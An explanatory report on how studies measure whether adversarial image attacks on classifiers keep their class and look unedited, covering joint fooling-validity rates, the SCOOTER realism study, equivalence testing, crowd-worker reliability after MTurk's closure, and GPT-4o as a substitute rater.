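Suppose workers match the intended label on 70 of 100 images, choose a different class for 10 and answer "N/A" for 20. The validity rate is 70%. If the researchers drop the images marked "N/A", the rate rises to 70 out of 80, or 88%, even though the dropped images were probably the most badly damaged.

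Skipped questions are harder to interpret. Dunn and colleagues discarded all the answers from any task in which a worker left more than 1% of the questions blank, because they took this as a sign of carelessness. That is reasonable if workers were rushing, but they might also skip a question because the digit is unreadable. Researchers can check whether skipped questions affect the result by recalculating the rate with every skipped image counted as a failure.

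Leaving out images on which workers disagree can have a larger effect. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, showed each fooling image to two MTurk workers, who could choose a class or say that the image did not belong to the dataset. The researchers called an image "valid" if both workers chose a class, even the wrong one, and discarded it if only one did.

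One of the programs Riccio and Tonella tested, Sinvad, generated 100 images of house numbers that were all supposed to be 5s. The two workers agreed about 74 of the images and accepted 67 of those as house numbers. The paper reports this as 90% valid, though it is 67% of all 100 images. Only 9% of the valid images, or about six, still showed a 5, so only about 6% of the full set was valid in the sense that matters for an attack. Riccio and Tonella report the loss of labels clearly, but a reader who saw only the 90% figure would wrongly think that most of the images had kept their label.

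Maryam and colleagues also say that they excluded images on which workers disagreed, but they calculated their percentages out of all the fooling images, so a disputed image lowers the score as much as a rejected one. The two papers' percentages for recognisable images are therefore not directly comparable, although the question and the number of workers per image were nearly the same.

The share of images that keep their class also depends on which classes are tested. In Song and colleagues' attack on the defence by Raghunathan and colleagues, the 0s, 3s, 4s, 6s, 8s and 9s have an average validity rate of 94%, compared with 86.6% for all ten digits. Maryam and colleagues tested two ImageNet classes with a diffusion model. At the larger step size, 63 of 73 fooling images of pizzas kept their label (86%), but only 46 of 87 fooling images of teddy bears did (53%). Riccio and Tonella used pizza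 as their only ImageNet class, to save computing time. Because the two classes differ so much, neither result is a good guide to the other 998 ImageNet classes.

### A spatial attack and a colour attack

The most common omission in attack papers is a rate that combines fooling and validity. For example, Xiao and colleagues report that stAdv, a spatial attack that bends images smoothly, fooled three classifiers of digits on 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of attempts, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers on 99.56% and 98.84%. Their human study, the realism test in which stAdv scored 47.01%, used ImageNet-like photographs instead of images from either of those datasets.

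These figures do not give a validity rate for the digits, because workers judged photographs and were not asked what the photographs showed. The researchers say the altered digits clearly still appear to belong to their original classes, and they print examples. They may well be right, but slight bending can close the gap at the top of a 4 and make it resemble a 9, so the digits needed a labelling study more than the photographs did.

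The classifier results and human study for the colour attack cAdv are better matched, since both use ImageNet. Bhattad and colleagues report that, with two of the attack's settings, three classifiers assigned the attacker's chosen label to between 99.72% and 100% of images. But the human study, in which cAdv's best realism score was 0.476, did not ask workers to name a class either, so the share of images that both fooled the classifier and kept their class is unknown.

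For most recoloured photographs that share is probably high, because the shapes do not change. Still, Bhattad and colleagues noticed that an attack with no limits on colour often produced colours typical of the target class, such as green for a golf cart. In one case a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the image a tench, a kind of fish, though a car was still plainly visible. A labelling study could show whether such colours ever lead people to choose the target class too, perhaps when the classes differ mainly in colour.

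The fooling rates also apply only to the classifier the attack was built against. Images that cAdv made to fool one classifier fooled it 99.83% of the time, but fooled two others only 28.56% and 31.00% of the time. Even if every image kept its class, the attack would succeed less than a third of the time against those two classifiers.

### The joint rate

A paper should report the share of all attempts in which the classifier gives a wrong label and people still give the intended one. If $F$ is the fooling rate and $V$ is the validity rate among fooling images, this joint rate is

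$$J=F\times V.$$

The multiplication is correct only if $V$ comes from fooling images. If researchers measured validity on all the attack images, including those that failed to fool the classifier, the two rates only set limits:

$$\max(0,\,F+V-1)\;\le\; J\;\le\;\min(F,\,V).$$

For example, an attack that fools the classifier on 60% of images and keeps the class on 80% has a joint rate between 40% and 60%. Multiplying the two rates gives 48%, but this is probably too high, because the classifier is more likely to give a different label to an image that has changed class.

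Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. Maryam and colleagues give enough detail to compare several choices. They made 100 starting pictures of teddy bears with each of three kinds of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and rebuild images; a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by competing with a network that tries to spot fakes; and a diffusion model. With the larger step size, the results were:

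| Generator | Usable starting pictures | Fooling images | Recognisable to people | Kept the label | Share of recognisable images | Share of all 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% | 9% |
| GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 32% | 23% |
| Diffusion model | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 56% | 46% |

The VAE ranks first if the rate is calculated over only the recognisable images and last if it is calculated over all 100 starts. Readers could work this out because the paper gives counts as well as percentages. The counts also contradict the text's claim that the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving CIFAR-10 images as the GAN. The diffusion model produced 37 and the GAN produced five, which is 32 more but only about seven times as many.

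Images that the classifier got wrong before the attack need a separate count. Engstrom and colleagues' search lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 31%, so the share of images the classifier got wrong rose from 24% to 69%. The attack caused new errors on 45% of all images, or 59% of those the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The fooling rate could be reported as 69%, 45% or 59%, provided the paper says which images the rate covers and measures validity on the same ones.

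Workers need to label only a sample of the images that fool the classifier. If 900 of 1,000 attempts fool it, researchers can show workers 200 of the 900, chosen at random. If workers judge that 160 of the 200 keep their class, then an estimated 72% of all attempts (80% of 90%) both fool the classifier and keep their class, with a 95% interval of about ±5 points. The paper should also report the number of attempts and the results for each class, and should count "N/A" answers and split votes as failures.

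For an attack that can restart without limit, the joint rate also shows how many images are needed for each real success. Song and colleagues kept searching until they had 1,000 fooling images of each digit, so their 86.6% is a share of the images found, not of the searches started. In the worked example that opens this section, the joint rate is 0.95%, so the attack needs about 105 images for each real success. An attacker who checked the fooling images by eye would find one usable image in every six.

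## Whether looking unedited shows that the class was kept

To calculate a joint rate, researchers need to know how many fooling images keep their intended label. Many attack papers have only a realism score, because they asked workers how real the images looked and never asked what they showed. That score could stand in for a validity rate only if images that look unedited also keep their class, but all four combinations are possible:

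| | Class kept | Class changed or lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks unedited** | A photograph of a car with slightly warmer colours | A flawless generated photograph of a basset hound, when the attacker asked for a beagle |
| **Looks edited** | A car with purple paint, purple tyres and a purple driver | A beagle smeared into a brown blur |

A realism study gives only the row totals of this table, and a labelling study gives only the column totals, so neither shows how many images belong in any one cell. If 80% of an attack's images look unedited and 80% keep their class, the share that does both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

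### Close in pixels, different in class

Early attack papers assumed that two images a small pixel distance apart must look alike, and so must show the same thing. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this with 399 people on Prolific. They made two altered versions of each image at about the same distance from the original. One version was meant to fool only a classifier, and the other to mislead people as well. Separate groups labelled the originals and the two versions, choosing from ten classes, so nobody could compare an altered image with its original. The last three columns give the share of answers that matched the original class:

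| Distance from the original | Images | Untouched | Made to fool a classifier | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% to 5% of pixels changed | MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean distance of 6 | CIFAR10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| No pixel changed by more than 0.1 | CIFAR10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member altered the digits in the last column by hand in a photo editor, changing slightly fewer pixels than the automatic attack did. None kept its label under a majority vote. People were almost as confident about these digits (4.19 out of 5) as about the untouched ones (4.47), so most had probably become clear examples of another digit. For the photographs made to mislead people, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise at all.

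The two versions of each photograph differed mainly in their structural similarity to the original, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. Sharif and colleagues raised it for one version and lowered it for the other. Structural similarity was a better guide than pixel distance in this experiment, but it can also fail badly. When they swapped one actor's face for another's in a portrait, the result scored 0.95 out of 1. The original portrait with random noise added scored only 0.87, though it still showed the right person.

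Sharif and colleagues used labels as an indirect test of similarity. They point out that the images must look different if two groups name different things, but are only probably similar if the groups name the same thing. One image could still have an obvious edit, like the purple car. Researchers would need to ask a different question to find out, for example, whether airport security staff would notice a disguise.

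### A competition that scored both

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest whose judges assessed both meaning and appearance. In the final round, the organisers ran each team's program on 5,000 photographs that the team had not seen. Judges saw only the images that fooled the classifier, each beside its original. Five people voted on whether the image's meaning had changed, and the majority decided. Five people also rated its quality on five levels, from basically the same as the original to barely identifiable.

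If $m$ is 1 when the meaning survived and 0 when it did not, and $q$ is the average quality rating, a team's score was

$$\sum_{\text{fooling images}} m\times\frac{q}{5}.$$

Chen and colleagues use 1 for the best quality level, but higher numbers count as better in the formula, so they presumably reversed the scale before adding up the scores.

An image that changed its meaning scored zero, however good it looked. This rule handles the generated basset hound correctly. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 and reports an average quality of 2.85 out of 5 for its fooling images, counting each image with a changed meaning as zero. The average could be 2.85 because every image kept its meaning but looked mediocre, or because 71% kept their meaning and averaged 4. Chen and colleagues publish only the totals from the final round, so readers cannot work out what share of the images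 kept their meaning.

The quality scale also mixes two criteria. Its top level requires the image to match the original, while its bottom levels depend on whether people can recognise the object. A neatly recoloured car would score lower for not matching the original, even if everyone still recognised it as a car.

This may help to explain why an ordinary pixel attack won a contest for attacks with no pixel limit. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes the winning method. The program starts with a small pixel limit and raises it in steps until a separate set of classifiers no longer recognises the image, so each photograph gets roughly the smallest change that works. Small changes are a sensible way to win when judges can see the original and give full marks for matching it.

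### Three conditions, one of them tested

The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example in SCOOTER, the study by Fazlija and colleagues, covers edited photographs but not images generated from scratch. It starts with a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker then changes it into $x'$ by a method that no pixel limit defines. The result counts if it meets three conditions:

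- People's most common label for $x'$ is the same as for $x$.
- The classifier gives $x'$ a different label from people's.
- People's average rating of how real $x'$ looks is close to their average rating for real photographs from the same source.

In symbols, with $R_H$ for a person's rating and $\Delta$ for the tolerance, the last condition is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\right|\le\Delta.$$

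Whether an image looks unedited should be judged against the dataset it came from. Many ImageNet photographs date from the early 2000s and have odd lighting or low resolution, so an attack image with the same faults should pass as unedited, even if it looks worse than a modern photograph. A purple car fails this test even though its class is obvious.

The main study had 346 participants in six separate groups, one for each attack. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attack images, one at a time and in random order, on a five-point scale: definitely modified (−2), probably modified (−1), unsure (0), probably real (+1) and definitely real (+2). *How Real Is Real?*, an earlier plan for the study, proposed a slider with 201 positions. The five-point scale still records more than a yes-or-no answer would, because it gives mild suspicion less weight than certainty.

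The instructions were to rate an image as modified if it had a filter, unusual colours, added noise or unnaturally sharp edges. Nobody had to say what an image showed. The study therefore tests whether the images look unedited, and a computer checks whether the classifier gave a wrong label, but the study assumes that the images kept their class.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

A study that compares the average realism ratings of attack images and real photographs can find "no significant difference" just because it has too few raters. Accepting this result as evidence that the attack images look as real would therefore give attackers a reason to recruit as few people as possible. Suppose five people rate real photographs 0.5 points higher on average, with a standard error of 0.4. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, yet the true gap could easily be more than a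 full point.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a fixed margin, and the data have to rule that out. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points and use a procedure called two one-sided tests. Let $\hat D$ be the average rating of real photographs minus that of attack images, and $s$ its standard error. The procedure calculates

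$$t_L=\frac{\hat D+0.2}{s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_U=\frac{\hat D-0.2}{s}.$$

A high $t_L$ is evidence against attack images looking over 0.2 points more real than photographs, and a low $t_U$ is evidence against their looking over 0.2 points less real. With 50 raters and a 5% significance level, the attack passes if $t_L$ is above about 1.68 and $t_U$ is below about −1.68. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

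Some invented results show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Observed gap | Standard error | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No significant difference | Passes |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | Significant difference | Passes |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | Significant difference | Fails |

In the third row, the gap is real but too small to matter. The studies in the first and last rows both fail the equivalence test, one because it is too imprecise to support any conclusion and the other because it found a large gap. A failed equivalence test therefore doesn't by itself show that people can spot the edits.

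The result also depends on the margin. In the two-second test of the bending attack stAdv, workers chose the attack image 47% of the time. If their answers were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 45.4% to 48.7%. The attack would pass with a margin of five points around 50% and fail with a margin of four, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the answers could get either result.

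Fazlija and colleagues derived their margin from the three colour-attack studies, which they ran first. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each study and recalculated the average rating of the real photographs. In the study with the widest spread, this average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or a little under 0.2 either side of the midpoint. The margin therefore reflects how much averages vary between groups of raters, not how large a gap would make a moderator suspicious. The spread was widest in that study partly because it had the most participants, so the random groups shared fewer people. Fazlija and colleagues also set the margin for the colour attacks after collecting the data. These objections don't change the result, because no attack came close to passing.

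### The ratings for six attacks

Three of the attacks change colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shift, cAdv, and NCF (Natural Color Fool), which takes colours from other photographs. The other three use a diffusion model, which can redraw parts of the picture. DiffAttack adjusts the model's compressed version of the photograph and is designed to preserve the layout. AdvPP steers the model towards images that the classifier gets wrong, while keeping their content close to the original's. ACA searches for new content that is plausible under the model.

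| Attack | People | Attempts that fooled the classifier | Average for attack images | Average for real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 74 | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 61 | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

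None of the attacks passed. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin, and the largest, for NCF, is almost 14 times.

Fazlija and colleagues treat each failed test as evidence that real photographs look more real than attack images by more than the margin of 0.2. Strictly, this is the mistake they warn against, since an imprecise study can fail the test even when the gap is within the margin. Their conclusion is still right, because they report $p$ = 1.000 for every test of the upper limit, so the reverse test, of whether the gap is larger than 0.2, gives a $p$-value below about 0.001 each time.

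The real photographs came from the same set of 2,966 in every study, but their average rating fell from about 1 to 0.59 when people saw them among AdvPP images. People also spent about 8.3 seconds on each picture in the AdvPP and ACA studies, compared with 6 to 6.6 in the others. Subtler edits seem to have made them suspicious of every picture. The gap between the real and attack images' averages within a study is therefore a fairer measure than the attack images' average alone. The hue shift did better than ACA on the attack images' average but slightly worse on the gap.

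Both measures are averaged over all the images in an attack, but the definition applies to a single image. An attack could therefore pass even if people were unsure whether half of its images were real, as long as they were certain enough that the rest were.

A seventh study tested an attack that Liu and colleagues designed to fool classifiers it had no access to. It changes a picture's style, such as its colours and textures, without a pixel limit. Only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled SCOOTER's classifier. Fifty people rated these 108 images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs. The gap of 1.01 is the smallest of the seven, but the attack still failed the equivalence test.

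The attack could hardly have passed the test. The two published $p$-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the 90% interval would have extended about 0.35 points either side of the observed gap. That interval would not have fitted inside the margin even if people had given both kinds of image the same average rating. The reversed test still shows that the gap is larger than 0.2, so people did notice the edits. But a future attack with equally scattered ratings would need more raters, and probably more images, to have a fair chance of passing.

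### What the attacks' inventors claimed

Hosseini and Poovendran say that their hue-shifted pictures look smooth and natural, and that the original object is recognisable in all of them. SCOOTER's ratings contradict the claim about appearance, at least for ImageNet photographs, but do not measure whether people can recognise the object.

Bhattad and colleagues had criticised the hue shift as easy to spot, but people in SCOOTER found cAdv's images easier to spot than hue-shifted ones. In cAdv's original paired test, workers had done about as well as if they were guessing. But they saw each pair only briefly, whereas SCOOTER's raters had practised on edited pictures and could look for as long as they liked.

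The contrast is sharpest for NCF. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the method's changes "human-imperceptible" and says that the images "still look very natural". Its main evidence is an automated quality score, which fell only from 5.03 for clean photographs to 4.94 for attacked ones. In SCOOTER, however, NCF got the lowest average rating of all, more than two-thirds of the way from "probably modified" to "definitely modified". NCF takes its colours from real scenes, with separate sets for each kind of region, such as cars or mountains, so each region could have a believable colour while the whole picture looks odd.

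The DiffAttack paper has "imperceptible" in its title, but according to Fazlija and colleagues, neither DiffAttack's inventors nor ACA's used human raters. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, who created AdvPP, did use them, and their older digit study tested whether people could still recognise the class. AdvPP's low realism rating does not contradict the result of that study, because a picture with a deformed background may still clearly show its main object.

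### A classifier that was hard to fool

Fazlija and colleagues ran the attacks against an adversarially trained classifier, so that small pixel changes would not be enough to fool it. They note that their images look more heavily edited than the examples in the papers that introduced the colour attacks. The attacks' inventors may have picked flattering examples, or the adversarially trained classifier may have forced the attacks to make larger changes.

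The second explanation is quite likely for the hue shift. The program changes only the hue at first, then allows increasingly large changes in saturation until the classifier makes a mistake or 1,000 attempts have failed. It will therefore tend to produce grey or garish pictures when the classifier is harder to fool, and the SCOOTER images did tend to look greyish.

It is less convincing for NCF, which tries many colour schemes and keeps the one that misleads the classifier most, even if a milder one would have worked. There is therefore no obvious reason for its colours to be gentler on easier targets. NCF also succeeded on 92% of photographs, so people rated nearly all the images it produced.

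Fazlija and colleagues ran the attack images through four ordinary classifiers to check whether their choice of classifier had affected the results. They found almost no relation between how real an image looked and how many of the four it fooled, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. This doesn't settle the question, because every image in the comparison had been built to fool the hardened classifier. A direct test would be to run the attacks against an ordinary classifier and collect new ratings. The researchers estimate that ratings for all six attacks would cost about $1,750.

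A hardened classifier is still a reasonable choice for testing how attacks perform against a defended system. But the results are weaker evidence about the images in the original papers, because most of those papers targeted ordinary classifiers.

The question people answered may matter more than the target. SCOOTER's raters knew they were looking for edits, and their instructions counted even a social-media filter as one. The real photographs were also unusually clean, because the researchers had removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, filters or visible noise. On a real platform, harmless uploads often have filters, so a moderator might see that a picture had been edited and have no reason to suspect an attack.

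### Which attacks probably kept the class

The four ordinary classifiers can also give a rough idea of whether a picture kept its class, which the ratings don't measure. A classifier that chooses among a thousand labels is unlikely to give a picture its original label by luck, so if at least one of the four gives that label, the picture probably contains recognisable signs of its class.

| Attack | Average realism rating | Images that at least one ordinary classifier labelled correctly |
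|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | −1.06 | 99% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 95% |
| NCF | −1.69 | 96% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 83% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 98% |
| ACA | −1.16 | 47% |

NCF's images looked the least real, but nearly all of them seem to have kept some evidence of their class, like the purple car. ACA's looked more real, yet all four classifiers missed the original label on more than half of them. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object abstractly. If some of these images no longer show their intended class, ACA's 43% success rate is too high.

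The classifiers' results are only indirect evidence of whether the images kept their class. ACA may have found a weakness that all four classifiers share, in which case people would still recognise the objects. A classifier can also give the right label because of the background, even after the object has become unrecognisable. The results are also weak evidence for classes that depend on colour, such as the green lizard to which NCF added prominent red colouring.

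The researchers have published the attack images with each one's ratings, so another team could ask new workers what the images show without rerunning the attacks. Combining the two sets of answers would put every image in one of the four cells. Labelling 200 randomly chosen ACA images would be enough to estimate the attack's validity rate to within about seven percentage points, and so to tell whether it usually keeps the class or loses it about half the time.

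## Whether crowd workers can be trusted, and whether models can replace them

New labels for ACA's images would be worth having only if the workers who gave them had looked at the pictures. Some workers click whichever button is nearest, and the effect on the result depends on the question. If a share $c$ of the answers are random clicks, a paired realism score of $s$ becomes

$$(1-c)\,s+\frac{c}{2},$$

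while a share $p$ of correct labels chosen from $k$ options becomes $(1-c)\,p+c/k$. On a rating scale centred on zero, like SCOOTER's, random answers average zero for both kinds of image, so the gap between them shrinks.

| What the study measures | No random answers | 20% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fakes taken as real, in pairs | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| Correct labels for clear images, ten options | 98% | 80% | 54% |
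| Correct labels for clear images, two options | 98% | 88% | 74% |
| Gap between ratings of real and attack images | 1.0 point | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Random clicking therefore makes an attack look better in a realism study and usually worse in a labelling study. A realism score near 50% means little unless the researchers checked that people were paying attention. But if 90% of individual answers match the intended label in a labelling study with ten options, at most 11% of the answers can have been random, even if every image was clear.

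Majority voting also corrects many of the label errors. If 20% of answers are random and workers choose from ten options, a clear image still passes a five-worker majority vote 95% of the time, although all five workers agree on it only 34% of the time. Voting protects less against workers who make the same careless errors. Workers who answer "yes" to every question like "Is this a beagle?" raise the validity rate, and only pictures deliberately shown with the wrong name would reveal them.

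### Screening workers

Dunn and colleagues admitted only MTurk workers with good track records. They hid a test in the instructions by telling workers to give particular answers to certain questions, and rejected about 10% of the work for failing it. In the labelling task they also mixed in images whose labels they already knew, and rejected almost no work for mislabelling them. This suggests that workers who skim instructions can still label digits correctly. The known images are the more relevant check for a labelling study because they test the work itself, though labelling a clear 7 correctly does not show how carefully a worker would label a smeared one. Bonuses and minimum times also discouraged rushing.

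In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues found that a good record did not guarantee attention. They hired 68 MTurk "masters", workers with a consistent history of success, and had them increase a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. In four of the trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and workers had to stop within two steps of that point. Only 42 workers did so in all four trials. The rule probably excluded some attentive people too, since holding down a key could carry them past the right step.

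Fazlija and colleagues give the most detailed account of how many participants fail screening. Of the 128 people they invited to their first experiment, 17 failed the colour-vision test despite having reported normal colour vision. Many of these 17 had not chosen "I don't see a digit" when they should have, which suggests that some were careless rather than colour-blind. Another 16 people failed the comprehension check, five failed the attention checks, and 16 left immediately, did not give consent or had technical problems. This left 74 (58%).

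Over all six experiments, 346 of 599 invited people gave usable answers, again 58%. The reasons for the losses are less certain in the later experiments. For DiffAttack, the published counts are inconsistent, with 56 of 85 people lost, which would leave 29, but 50 complete sets of answers.

The checks are hard to pass by luck. A person clicking at random would find the edited picture in at least five of the six practice pairs about 11% of the time. Of the six attention checks, three are badly corrupted images that workers must rate as modified, and three contain written instructions. A random clicker would get through the attention checks about 1% of the time. However, all six come in the first three-quarters of the task, so they cannot detect a worker who loses interest near the end.

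The practice pairs also screen out people who cannot spot an edited picture. This suits a study of alert viewers, but it may make an attack look easier to detect than it would be for the public. The effect is probably small, since the researchers made the practice edits conspicuous and removed the hardest ones.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Song, Dunn, Xiao, Bhattad and their colleagues recruited people on MTurk, but nobody can now repeat their studies with the same pool of workers. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon also stopped offering MTurk workers through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two of its services for ordering labels and human reviews.

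The quality of MTurk answers was poor by mid-2025. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific in July and August 2025, accepting only Americans whose earlier work had an approval rate above 98%. They flagged 41 of 49 people on MTurk (84%) and 4 of 50 on Prolific (8%) who either admitted using an AI tool or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

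Of the MTurk participants, 41% had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those accounts may have belonged to one operation. This would distort a majority vote more than random clicking, because five accounts run by one person could repeat the same mistake five times.

The flagged participants also did worse on a multiple-choice reading comprehension question. Only 67% answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers suspect that these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Participants in a labelling study do almost nothing but click buttons, so careless clicking would do more harm there than chatbot use.

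Fully automated respondents were a smaller problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like they came from old-fashioned scripts than from chatbots. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than automated respondents did.

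Prolific funded that study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the detector, as Retraction Watch reports in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Xu and Malkin's survey independently supports the poor result for MTurk. The good result for Prolific also has some outside support. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check that only 17% of AI agents passed.

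The decline of MTurk does not discredit the attack studies of 2018 and 2019, which took place before workers had chatbots that could answer for them. Song and colleagues' workers also labelled clean digits almost perfectly. Later studies need more scrutiny. *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits photographs to test classifiers, reports that MTurk workers found the original label intact in 299 of 300 edited ImageNet images. That score rules out random clicking but not a habit of approving everything. But workers in the same study did reject some images, judging that pedestrians had survived the editing in only 85% of the street scenes that tested for them.

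### Workers who ask a chatbot

The best measurement of AI use on Prolific comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers with those workers' 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

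The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which is not true of all Prolific workers.

Estimates from particular tasks can be far higher. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies, including long-winded summaries and answers in which the supposed participant mentioned not being human. Those were written answers, and the temptation to use a chatbot is presumably weaker in an image study, where typing "dog" or pressing a button is quicker than uploading a picture.

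Restricting workers to fixed answers does not prevent AI assistance. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, while Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only free text. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says a separate check introduced in February 2026 looks for bots on every question. A person who selects an answer that a chatbot gave them would presumably pass it. Researchers seldom notice the assistance either, since they approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions.

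If 1% of the answers in a labelling study came from chatbots, they could change the share of matching answers by at most one percentage point. Chatbot answers are more worrying when they are concentrated in a small study, where one worker might use a vision model to label a whole block of images. If the attack also misleads that model, the study records the model's mistake as a human judgment.

### Cheap ratings of realism

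Some researchers would rather use a model openly. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, as a substitute for their raters. They gave it instructions based on the human ones and showed it one image at a time. Rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a human study of one attack. At that price, researchers can have the model rate every image instead of a sample, and repeat the ratings whenever they change the attack.

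In the table, a GPT-4o rating counts as correct if it is positive for a real photograph or negative for an attack image. The last column combines eight standard image metrics. For each metric, the best of the six attacks gets five points and the worst gets none, so the maximum is 40.

| Images | Rated correctly by GPT-4o | Average rating | Gap from real photographs | Points from image metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
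| Real photographs | 95.8% | 1.81 | | |
| Hue shift | 89.1% | −0.91 | 2.71 | 21 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | 3.22 | 19 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | 3.31 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | 3.32 | 21 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | 1.31 | 17 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | 2.44 | 11 |

GPT-4o identified nearly all of NCF's garish images as modified but missed seven in ten of AdvPP's, even though people on average rated those as modified. It did worst on AdvPP, the subtlest attack, where a human study is most informative.

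GPT-4o's average ratings are more encouraging. It still rated AdvPP's images 1.31 points below real photographs, a slightly wider gap than people gave them. Ranking the six attacks by this gap gives the same order as the human ratings, except that DiffAttack moves from third most visible to first. Part of the trouble with AdvPP is the cut-off at zero, which is lenient for a model that gives real photographs an average of 1.81. A higher cut-off would catch more attack images but also reject more real ones.

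Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a preliminary screen, which is reasonable if researchers use it only to reject attacks. If the model marks most of an attack's images as modified, people will almost certainly notice the edits too, so researchers can save the £215. If it passes the images as unmodified, as it did with AdvPP, they still need human raters. Newer models may well do better, but somebody would have to compare them with human ratings before relying on them.

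The image metrics did much worse. They ranked NCF, the attack that people spotted most easily, as the most realistic by a wide margin, and AdvPP second from last. The number of images may be one reason. Several of the metrics compare a set of attack images with a set of real ones, and some of these distances tend to be larger for small sets. NCF fooled the classifier often enough to supply about 2,700 images, while AdvPP supplied about 240. On the Fréchet distance, a common metric of this kind, NCF scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865, where lower is better. NCF may therefore have been rated more realistic partly because it fooled the classifier more often.

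Metrics that compare each image with its own original avoid this problem, but the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tried were not much better at predicting people's ratings. The most consistent, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those ratings, and for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA the correlation was close to zero. Attack papers still use such scores. For example, *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) evaluates its generated images with two measures of similarity and one of quality.

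### Naming what the picture shows

GPT-4o's realism ratings are no better than human ones at showing that an image kept its class. The model is probably better at naming the object than at rating realism.

The evidence comes mainly from efforts to correct ImageNet's labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that about 12% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs have a wrong label and that a third need more than one. It reports from experience that a language model that accepts images labels them better than crowd workers who lack training or expertise, and that people working with the model do better than either alone. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators reviewed difficult photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with their earlier labels. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

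This is an advantage over the crowd, because a model that can use all thousand class names could distinguish one terrier breed from another in an attack image. But these two studies used ordinary photographs, not images altered to mislead a machine.

Some projects already use models to check the class of generated images. *SafeFix* (2025), a method for repairing classifiers with extra training images, asks two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, whether the object in each image has the original label, and keeps the image only if the answer is yes. Crowd workers accept too many labels when asked such yes-or-no questions, and models might too, so a check on attack images should also ask about the label the classifier gave.

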